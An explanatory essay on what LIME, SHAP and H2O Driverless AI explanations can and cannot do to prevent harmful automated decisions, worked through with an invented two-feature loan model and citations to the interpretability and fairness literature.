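# LIME, SHAP and H2O Driverless AI: what explaining an AI decision can and cannot do to prevent harm

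## Automated decisions, and where an explanation could stop a bad one

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, a job interview or a visit from a social worker. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes facts about a new case and returns a number or a class. Many models are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers have built separate tools to explain their outputs. Two of the best known are LIME (2016), which imitates a model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, and SHAP (2017), which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. H2O Driverless AI is a commercial product that builds models and supplies explanations of this kind. Supporters hope such explanations will help prevent harmful decisions, while critics object that explaining a decision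 does not prevent it.

### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented lender with an invented model. The model uses two facts about each applicant, which are its features. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. P is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged, and 0 if not. From these the model computes a score, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay:

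risk score = 0.10 + 0.10·D + 0.20·P + 0.20·D·P

The lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.50, which is its cut-off, and lends to everyone else. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| High debt (D) | Flagged postcode (P) | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | refuse |

An applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode scores 0.60 and is refused. Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal. The last term of the formula, which counts only when both are present, raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60, above the cut-off. Statisticians call such a term an interaction, and it makes it harder to give each feature its own share of the score.

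The lender turns the model's score into a decision by applying a cut-off. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, trace a project from data collection to deployment and place the choice of cut-off after training. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, regard that choice as an ethical one, because any cut-off accepts some mistakes. Suppose the score of 0.60 is exactly right, so that 60 in every 100 such applicants would default. The lender also refuses the other 40, who would have repaid. If it moved its cut-off to 0.65, it would lend to all 100 without changing the model. LIME and SHAP normally explain the score, so their output does not show the cut-off that turned 0.60 into a refusal.

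### Reading a model and explaining one

The loan formula is an interpretable model. Anyone can work through it with a pencil, so it needs no separate explanation. A real lender may prefer something much larger, such as an ensemble of many decision trees. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the choice as one between a directly interpretable model and an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output computed by a separate method after the model is built. Often that method fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the imitation cannot be perfect, because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it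 matches what the model actually does.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model. It might show that a flagged postcode raises the risk score, especially for people with high debt. A local explanation describes one prediction. It might show how much of an applicant's risk score of 0.60 comes from their debt and how much from their postcode. LIME and SHAP both produce these amounts, which are called attributions.

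In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The loan formula is enough to answer all three. The factors were debt and postcode. The score would have been 0.20 without the postcode flag and 0.30 without the debt, so either change would have led to a loan. A neighbour with the same debt who lives one street outside the flagged area gets a loan because her P is 0.

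These answers describe the model and establish nothing for certain about the applicant. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. For example, living in a flagged postcode need not cause anyone to default, because the postcode may be a proxy for something the lender did not measure.

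### What can be wrong with a refusal

The most obvious harm is a wrong prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that misjudges the person, who would have repaid, from one that misjudges what the person's features warrant. If only 45 in 100 people with high debt and a flagged postcode default, the correct score is 0.45, and the lender broke its own rule by refusing. Or the lender may hold an old address for an applicant who moved out of the flagged area last year, in which case her correct score is 0.20. A local explanation may well expose the old address, since it draws attention to the postcode and she knows where she lives. It doesn't show that 0.60 should have been 0.45, because the software computes the explanation from the model, which doesn't contain the true default rate.

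A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Developers train it to predict a target, an outcome they have data for, which may be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists this among seven recurrent flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. One of its cases is ImpactPro, a product from the health company Optum that predicts healthcare costs to help select patients for a programme for those at high medical risk. Some patients have worse access to care and so cost less than their illness would suggest. A low prediction for such a patient can be accurate, and an accurate explanation of it would show why the predicted costs were low, but not that costs were the wrong thing to predict. The invented lender would make the same mistake if it cared about unpaid loans but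 trained its model on late payments.

Collecting more data does not fix a model trained to predict a flawed target. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers whose systems both work badly for women. One has a smile detector trained on too few pictures of women, and it improves when she collects more. The other has a hiring model trained on human assessors' ratings of candidates, and adding more women does not improve it because the problem is in the ratings themselves.

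The remaining harm is an unfair pattern across a group. Suppose most residents of the flagged postcodes belong to one ethnic minority. Among applicants with high debt, the lender then refuses everyone inside those postcodes and no one outside them, even if it never records anyone's ethnicity. The scores might even be accurate, if past disadvantage has made defaults more common there. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which persists however well the data are measured. A local explanation of one refusal would include the postcode, which is a clue, but it would not show who else the lender had refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, so they want statistical evidence alongside explanation, such as a comparison of approval rates for men and women with other factors held equal. But these figures cannot establish who was to blame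 for a particular decision.

### The criticism

To explain the refusal, the software takes the model and the applicant's features, sometimes with other cases for comparison, and works out what drove the score. This calculation doesn't change the score of 0.60, the formula, the cut-off or the refusal. This follows from how the methods work and needs no experiment.

Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, argues that understanding how a biased model reached a result will do little for trust unless testing, evaluation and accountability measures then reduce the problems that are found. Her example is the simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England. It gave weight to each school's past results, which favoured rich schools. Students protested in cities around the country when they learned this, but by then they already had their grades.

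Martens and colleagues go further and argue that explanations can themselves do harm by creating an "illusion of accountability" while the true reasons escape scrutiny. In one of their credit-scoring examples, an explanation cites stable employment when the model does not use it. In another, a bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but withholds the shorter, equally available explanation that a man with her record would have been approved. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a paper of advice for practitioners, similarly warns that explanatory techniques can be misused as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes". It counts H2O Driverless AI among the commercial products that offer such techniques.

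### Where someone could step in

Defenders of explanation reply that people can act on what it shows them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that explanation can prevent errors by exposing the logic of a decision, but that society has no reason to spend resources on an explanation nobody can act on. The critics accept much of this, and Martens and colleagues include correcting erroneous reasoning and improving models among the purposes of explanation. The dispute is therefore mostly about how often people can act on an explanation, and whether they do.

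Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce a risk only if they have the power to change something, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. An explanation may add to that person's knowledge, but even a perfect one does not ensure the other three conditions. The practical test for LIME, SHAP and the products built on them is whether someone sees the fault, has time to respond and has the authority to change the outcome. That could happen before the model's release, at the moment of decision, or afterwards.

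Before release, a developer or an independent validator can run explanations on test cases. The criticism is weakest here because the lender has not yet refused anyone. A validator who sees how heavily the invented model relies on the postcode flag can ask what it records, find out who lives there, and have the feature removed. Engineers do use the tools at this stage. Brookings cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations, based on roughly 30 interviews, which found that organisations mostly used explanations internally, for sanity checks by engineers and researchers and to search for spurious correlations. This does not show that fewer people came to harm. A validator who finds the fault a week before launch, but has no power to delay it, may not prevent any harm.

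A loan officer who sees the score and its explanation before the letter goes out might spot the old address and, with the power to override the model, prevent this refusal. But Sterz and colleagues insist that having someone observe is not enough, and they warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the human's input by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns what people felt, but it suggests that authority and understanding are not entirely separate. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European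 Commission's *Article 26* page.

Liao and Varshney report studies in which people used explanations less effectively when they were short of time. Many decisions have no human reviewer at all. Wang and colleagues collected company claims that roughly three quarters of the lender Upstart's loans were fully automated, and that Velogica, a life-insurance system, used human underwriters for less than 5% of applications.

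After a refusal, the explanation may reach the applicant, a court or a regulator. It can no longer prevent the refusal, but it may help someone reverse it before it does more damage, or stop the same fault from affecting the next applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two responses. The applicant can contest the decision, arguing that it was wrong and the lender should reverse it, or she can seek recourse by accepting it and changing her circumstances, perhaps by paying off debt, to get a different answer next time. The lender decides in either case, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that someone could use against them. Brookings concludes more generally that users should not have to force changes themselves.

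Courts and regulators have the authority, but they get involved late and may not use it. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, which Brookings dates to 2017, the court ruled that neither a criminal risk-assessment algorithm's lack of explainability nor its potential racial bias violated due process. When the law responds to a bad decision, it usually assigns blame and provides compensation, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues. A regulator that made the invented lender drop the postcode flag would protect every later applicant with high debt in those areas. The applicant who scored 0.60 would still not have her loan unless the regulator also made the lender review its old refusals.

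## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. The software makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small surrogate model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, arguing that a model too complicated to understand as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

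### From altered copies to a list of weights

Before running LIME, someone chooses the pieces that the explanation will be about. For a text these are usually its words, even if the model works on something less readable. For an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and for a table they are categories or ranges, such as "income between 25,000 and 50,000". Ribeiro and colleagues call this the interpretable representation. Each piece is marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the original case is a row of ones.

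LIME then switches pieces off at random and records the model's output. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plainer introduction by the same researchers, uses a photograph of a tree frog. LIME greys out some patches of the photograph, records the model's probability for "tree frog", and repeats this with other patches. The patches with the highest weights covered the frog's face. The model's next guess was "pool table", and the explanation suggests this was because the frog's eyes and hands look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

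An income can't be switched off, so LIME needs a different procedure for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make each copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. For each feature, the surrogate's input is 1 if the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's, and 0 otherwise.

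Copies close to the original count for more. In the 2016 paper each copy has the weight

exp(−distance²/σ²)

where σ is the kernel width. An exact copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has a weight of about 0.02. A small σ confines the explanation to near neighbours of the case, while a very large one treats all the copies almost equally.

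LIME's explanation is the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. L adds up the squared differences between model and surrogate, each multiplied by π(z), so a mismatch on a close copy counts more than the same mismatch on a distant one. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and set Ω to zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they use a shortcut called K-Lasso. It selects the K features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then sets their coefficients with a weighted least-squares fit.

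The LIME package differs from the paper in some details. According to its documentation, the package makes 5,000 copies to explain one row of a table, and it uses Lasso to select features only if the user asks for it. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Two analysts who say they used LIME may therefore have run somewhat different calculations.

### The refused loan applicant

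The invented lender's applicant has high debt (D = 1) and a flagged postcode (P = 1), and the model gives her a risk score of 0.60. Two yes/no features give only four possible profiles, so LIME can use each one once. Let w be the weight of a copy with one feature flipped. The squared distance is the number of flipped features, so a copy with both flipped has weight w × w.

| D | P | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate at w = 1 | Surrogate at w = 0.25 |
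|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.592 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | w | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | w | 0.25 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | w² | 0.05 | −0.028 |

The weighted linear fit has these coefficients:

- high debt: 0.10 + 0.20/(1 + w)
- flagged postcode: 0.20 + 0.20/(1 + w)

At w = 1, where all four profiles count equally, LIME attributes 0.20 to the debt and 0.30 to the postcode. At w = 0.25, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.85, the figures are 0.26 and 0.36. The lender's formula and the applicant are the same in both cases, and there was no random sampling, so the difference comes only from the kernel width, which the user chooses.

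The cause is the interaction term of 0.20 in the lender's formula. A linear surrogate has no such term, so the coefficient for each feature includes a share of the 0.20. That share is 1/(1 + w), the fraction of the total weight that falls on copies that keep the other feature. At w = 1 the share is one half, and each coefficient is the average effect of removing one problem across people with and without the other. As w shrinks towards zero, the share approaches one and the coefficients approach 0.30 and 0.40, the amounts by which the score would fall if the applicant removed one problem and kept the other. Both results are reasonable to report, but they measure different things, and a bar chart of the coefficients looks much the same either way.

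The debt coefficient also depends on how the software draws its copies. For categorical features, the LIME package draws values in the proportions found in the training data. If one applicant in ten lives in a flagged postcode, the debt coefficient in a large sample would fall to about 0.12 at w = 1, because few copies would have the flag that increases debt's effect on the score. LIME can therefore attribute 0.12, 0.20 or 0.26 of the same applicant's score to her debt, under the same model.

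At w = 1 the surrogate also gives the applicant a score of 0.55, where the model gives 0.60. A surrogate fitted with the narrower kernel closes most of this gap, but it fits distant profiles worse and predicts an impossible probability of −0.028 for someone with neither problem. That error matters little for explaining this applicant's score, but it can seriously mislead a reader who takes the surrogate as a description of how the lender treats everyone.

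### How much the answer varies between runs

Thirty yes/no features would give more than a billion possible profiles, so LIME has to use a random sample. Two runs on the same applicant therefore use different copies and give somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies count for little.

Later experiments support this for some models and cases but not for others. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several documents. For one document that the model had to classify as about electronics or cryptography, LIME selected the same three words every time, including "crypto". When the classes were Christianity and atheism, it could select different words in different runs. The researchers also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores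 criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age. This was a useful warning about the imitation, but only indirect evidence about COMPAS.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and ran LIME five times on each of 120 people. The top three features were typically the same from run to run, and the rankings of all twelve features had a median correlation of 0.944. The sizes of the weights were less consistent. Age's share of the total weight varied about five times as much between runs as it did with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 pictures, in which the rankings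 of the top ten patches had an agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on the model being explained. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports a stability score of 0.791 for LIME's explanations of a random forest and 0.636 for its explanations of LightGBM, another kind of tree ensemble. A lender that changed its model could therefore get less stable explanations, even with the same LIME settings.

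Random variation is the easiest of LIME's problems to reduce. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they recommend using as many copies as possible. But those values can still be misleading.

### When LIME recovers a model and when it misses a feature

To check whether those values are right, Garreau and von Luxburg studied models so simple that a person can already see which features matter. Their *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses a simplified LIME on linear models, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. It shows that LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's own. With ten features and the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave about 11.4 to the first feature, −4.1 to the second and roughly zero to the other eight, which the model does not use. Both signs were right, but the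 sizes were quite different even though the model weights the two features equally. When the researchers changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers the default software. There the kernel width has no effect on the explanation of a linear model. The loan example behaves in the same way, since the 0.10 and 0.20 from its linear terms stay put and only the interaction's share moves. The bins, however, can make a feature vanish. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that

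LIME's coefficient = the model's slope × (average value in the applicant's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

Suppose a second invented lender has a linear model that subtracts 0.004 from the risk score for every extra 1,000 of income, and that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000. An applicant earns 55,000. With four bins, hers runs from 50,000 to 75,000 and has an average income of 62,500. The other three average about 45,800, so LIME calculates that her income lowers her risk score by about 0.067. With five bins, hers runs from 40,000 to 60,000 and averages 50,000. The other four also average 50,000, so LIME calculates that her income has no effect. Garreau and von Luxburg ran a similar test on a linear model with ten features. Every coefficient moved close to zero when they switched from four bins to five, both in the formula and in 100 runs.

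The default software also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two people whose features all fall in the same bins. With four bins, applicants earning 51,000 and 74,000 would get the same explanation if their other features matched. At 49,000, income would count against an applicant by 0.067 instead of in her favour.

For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted such a model to data about wine and found a feature whose LIME coefficient changed sign as they widened the kernel, so users with different settings could disagree about whether it raised or lowered the prediction. They advise keeping the kernel wide and consider the default satisfactory. But wide settings can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data in which a decision tree sorted cases into six groups and three features decided the label inside each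 group. With its default sampling range, LIME often picked the features used to sort the cases and missed the ones that decided the label. When the researchers cut the range to a tenth for one such case, LIME found the right features. *Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that LIME struggles to find the locally important variables when a model follows different rules in different regions, and that the kernel width is hard to choose when there are many features.

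Text suits LIME better. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that for linear models, a word's LIME coefficient is roughly proportional to what the word contributes in the model. Results from 100 runs at the default settings agreed with the theory.

For a validator looking for a harmful feature, a non-zero weight is more informative than a zero weight. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and their result is not limited to linear models. So if the postcode keeps a clearly non-zero weight over many runs, the validator has good reason to think the model uses it. The model may still use the postcode when its weight is zero, because the choice of bins may have cancelled out its effect.

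### Checking the fit and steadying the result

Ribeiro and colleagues warned of two problems. First, the chosen pieces may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no selection of patches can explain the label, because the whole photograph is sepia. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

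The LIME package returns the surrogate's prediction for the case and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A lender could print "model 0.60, surrogate 0.55" beside the explanation without extra computation. A bar chart of the weights alone doesn't show how well the surrogate fits. In Patel's census experiment, the median R² was 0.545, which means the surrogate missed almost half of the variation, and R² fell below 0.5 for about a fifth of the explanations.

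A high R² doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation either. In the loan example it is about 0.93 at w = 1 and 0.97 at w = 0.25, so both explanations pass any sensible threshold, yet they differ on how much each feature contributed. When Patel replaced exact ages with coarse age bands, the median R² also barely changed, even in the condition where LIME's weight on age changed by more than its usual noise. The fit is worth reporting, but someone also has to rerun LIME with other random draws and settings to see what changes.

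*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several variants of the algorithm. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws nearby copies instead of drawing distant ones and then discounting them. DLIME replaces random copies with clusters of similar real cases, so it gives the same answer every time. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances fit against stability. H2O Driverless AI has its own variant, K-LIME. These variants can make explanations more consistent, but the answer in the loan calculation depended on w even though the calculation involved no randomness. An automatic search for the kernel width produces one answer without showing the applicant that there were others.

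*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a more flexible one. Its method, HF-LIME, had lower and less variable error than LIME in tests on diabetes and wine data, but its explanations are more complex. If the surrogate for the loan model included the interaction, it would be the same as the lender's formula. That formula is easy to understand with two features, but a surrogate with hundreds would bring back the difficulty that led people to use LIME.

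The results on LIME's stability and theory are a strong argument against quoting one LIME weight to an applicant as though it were a measured fact. They are a much weaker argument against using LIME to find features the model should not rely on, which is how its inventors first demonstrated it. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews this literature and concludes that adopting LIME, SHAP and similar methods may be worse than not using them, but the results on LIME do not support so broad a conclusion.

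### A classifier that relied on the word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using the 20 newsgroups dataset of online discussion posts. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, which would normally be a reason to trust it.

LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. The researchers found that "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not expose the problem. Removing the headers did not solve it, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

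To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 new web pages on each side. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 69.0% on the new pages, despite scoring lower on the held-back posts, at 88.6%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have picked the worse classifier, but in the paper's experiments people who saw the explanations mostly avoided that mistake.

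The example suits LIME well. The fault appeared as a word near the top of a list, so the exact weight on "Posting" did not matter, and Patel's results suggest that the top of the list is the part that stays stable. Any reader would also see that the word was irrelevant. A postcode flagged in a loan explanation looks much more plausible, so a validator could easily overlook it.

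## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

The exact attributions in SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) always add up to the gap between the prediction being explained and an average prediction, unlike LIME's weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took the rule for dividing this gap from cooperative game theory. With this rule, users no longer have to choose LIME's kernel width, but they still have to make other choices that can change the answer just as much.

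### Sharing a joint gain

Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall. Ana alone would earn 10 a day, Ben alone would earn 15, and together they earn 30. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for splitting such a sum. The partners are assumed to arrive one at a time in random order, and each partner's share is the average amount their arrival adds to earnings. Ana adds 10 if she comes first and 15 if she comes second, so her share is 12.5. Ben adds 15 or 20, so his is 17.5. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this share as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

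For n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, where |S| is the number of members in S and v(S) is what S earns on its own. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of arrival orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i.

Shapley derived this formula from requirements that Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Symmetry means that renaming the players doesn't change what they get. Linearity means that if the same players play two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two. No other rule meets all of these requirements. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley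 Value*, showed that it is enough to impose them on the game being analyzed and the combinations of smaller games inside it. The requirements therefore determine every player's share once someone has defined the game.

### The loan applicant as a game

SHAP applies the rule to a prediction by treating the features as players and the score as their earnings. A group's earnings are the average score the model gives when only the features in that group are known. Calculating that average requires background data, a set of reference cases that supply values for the unknown features.

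In the invented lender's background data, half the people have high debt (D), half live in a flagged postcode (P), and the two traits are independent. The applicant has both.

| What is known about the applicant | Average score | Rise above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.30 | 0 |
| high debt | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| flagged postcode | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The rises are Ana and Ben's earnings divided by 100, so the shares are too:

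- high debt: ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.125
- flagged postcode: ½ × (0.45 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.175

Together they make 0.30, the gap between the applicant's 0.60 and the average of 0.30.

SHAP also has to divide the effect of the formula's interaction term. Of the 0.125 for debt, 0.05 comes from debt's own term and 0.075 from the interaction. A bar chart of the two attributions does not show this split. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) computes an interaction index alongside the attributions. For two features, the index is the score with both known, minus each score with only one known, plus the score with neither: 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.05. The positive sign means that the two problems together add more to the score than the sum of what each adds alone.

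### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Lundberg and Lee restate Shapley's requirements as three properties of an explanation:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the base value add up to the model's output for this case.
- Missingness: a feature marked as absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

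For instance, if the invented lender raised the postcode's own term from 0.20 to 0.25, the postcode's attribution would rise from 0.175 to 0.20. Missingness is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to absent features. Every feature in an ordinary loan application is present, so missingness doesn't cover a feature that the model receives but ignores.

Under the theorem, only the Shapley formula gives an additive explanation with all three properties. LIME with its usual settings therefore violates at least one of them, as in the earlier loan calculation, where the surrogate gave a score of 0.55 and the model gave 0.60. Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human intuition. In one test, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms, and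 their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that people find Shapley's division natural when they know the score for every combination of inputs, but a loan applicant doesn't have that information.

The proof holds "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for one way of representing a case with some features missing, but it doesn't determine which way to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways in the literature that give very different attributions for the same model and case, and concludes that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the theorem rules out many other ways of dividing the score once that choice is made. But a lender can't cite the theorem as proof that 0.175 is the one correct figure for the postcode.

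*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also questions the requirement that Shapley values add up when games are added together, which game theorists have called mathematically convenient but less innocent than the others. The requirement suits models that add up separate effects, but the results can be uninformative for a model that multiplies its features. If those features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

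### A group label the model never uses

Suppose the lender's files also hold a label G, which is 1 for members of an ethnic minority. Every member lives in a flagged postcode and nobody else does, so G always equals P. The lender's formula doesn't contain G. Whether SHAP assigns any of the score to G depends on how the software fills in the missing features.

The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. When only G is known, it draws D and P from all the background data, and the average score stays at 0.30. G never changes the score, so its attribution is zero, and the other attributions don't change.

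The observational version fills in the unknown features from cases that share the known ones. When only G is known, it averages the predictions for people with G = 1. They all live in flagged postcodes, so the average rises to 0.45. Knowing G therefore gives the same average as knowing P, and whichever is added second changes nothing. Over the six possible orders, the postcode adds 0.15 in two, 0.20 in one and nothing in three, so it gets an average of 0.083, as does G.

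| Version | High debt | Flagged postcode | Group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Debt's share has also risen, from 0.125 to 0.133, although nothing about debt has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result that adding a redundant copy of one feature changes the observational attributions of the others, and that the two copies' combined attribution differs from the original feature's. They point out that if one copy is a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of effectively the same model would produce different numbers.

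Suppose a rival lender's formula uses G where the first lender's uses P. Both formulas would give every real applicant the same score, and the observational version would give identical explanations for both. The interventional version would assign 0.175 to the group label at the rival and nothing to it at the first lender. Someone who wants to know whether a lender's program takes ethnicity as an input therefore needs the interventional version. The observational version reflects what each fact about a person reveals about her score, whether or not the program uses that fact.

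### The dispute over which version is right

The disagreement began with the original paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values observationally. The averages this definition requires are hard to estimate, so they proposed a shortcut that assumes the features are independent. In practice, this shortcut gives the interventional version instead.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined by the shortcut. An explanation concerns a program, and the program's inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world. They would therefore measure an input's effect by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do. Their example is a function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the original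 definition assigns half of that difference, 0.25, to x₂, even though the function ignores it.

They also run simulations with linear models, in which the interventional version is far more accurate. But they define the correct attribution as the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what the interventional version computes for a linear model. The simulations therefore measure how much the versions differ, and the case for preferring one depends on the argument about causes.

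Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the observational version can mislead auditors. Even if a model doesn't use a feature that a fairness rule forbids, that feature may receive a large attribution, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model broke the rule. In their linear model of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no influence on the prediction, yet all seven received attributions. They also show that when software estimates the averages directly from the training data, an applicant who shares no exact values with anyone else gets equal attributions for all her features, whatever the model does, because each value alone is enough to single her out. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but there is no obvious rule for how close a match must be.

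Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, defend both versions for different purposes in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result, too, is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional ranking starts with the feature that changes the output most when replaced by its average.

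The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one did. The model used only some of the genes in correlated groups, so the interventional ranking, which is faithful to the model, missed genes that affected the response. The observational version suits a biologist, who uses the model only to learn about the cells. A refused applicant wants to know about the model itself, which is a good reason to give her the interventional version.

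Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational version could help expose a model that relies on a proxy for a sensitive feature, though they note that simpler methods exist. A simpler method works better in the loan example. The observational attribution of 0.083 for the group label suggests a problem, but a plain comparison by group shows that the average score is 0.45 for the minority and 0.15 for everyone else, and that the lender refuses half of the minority and nobody else.

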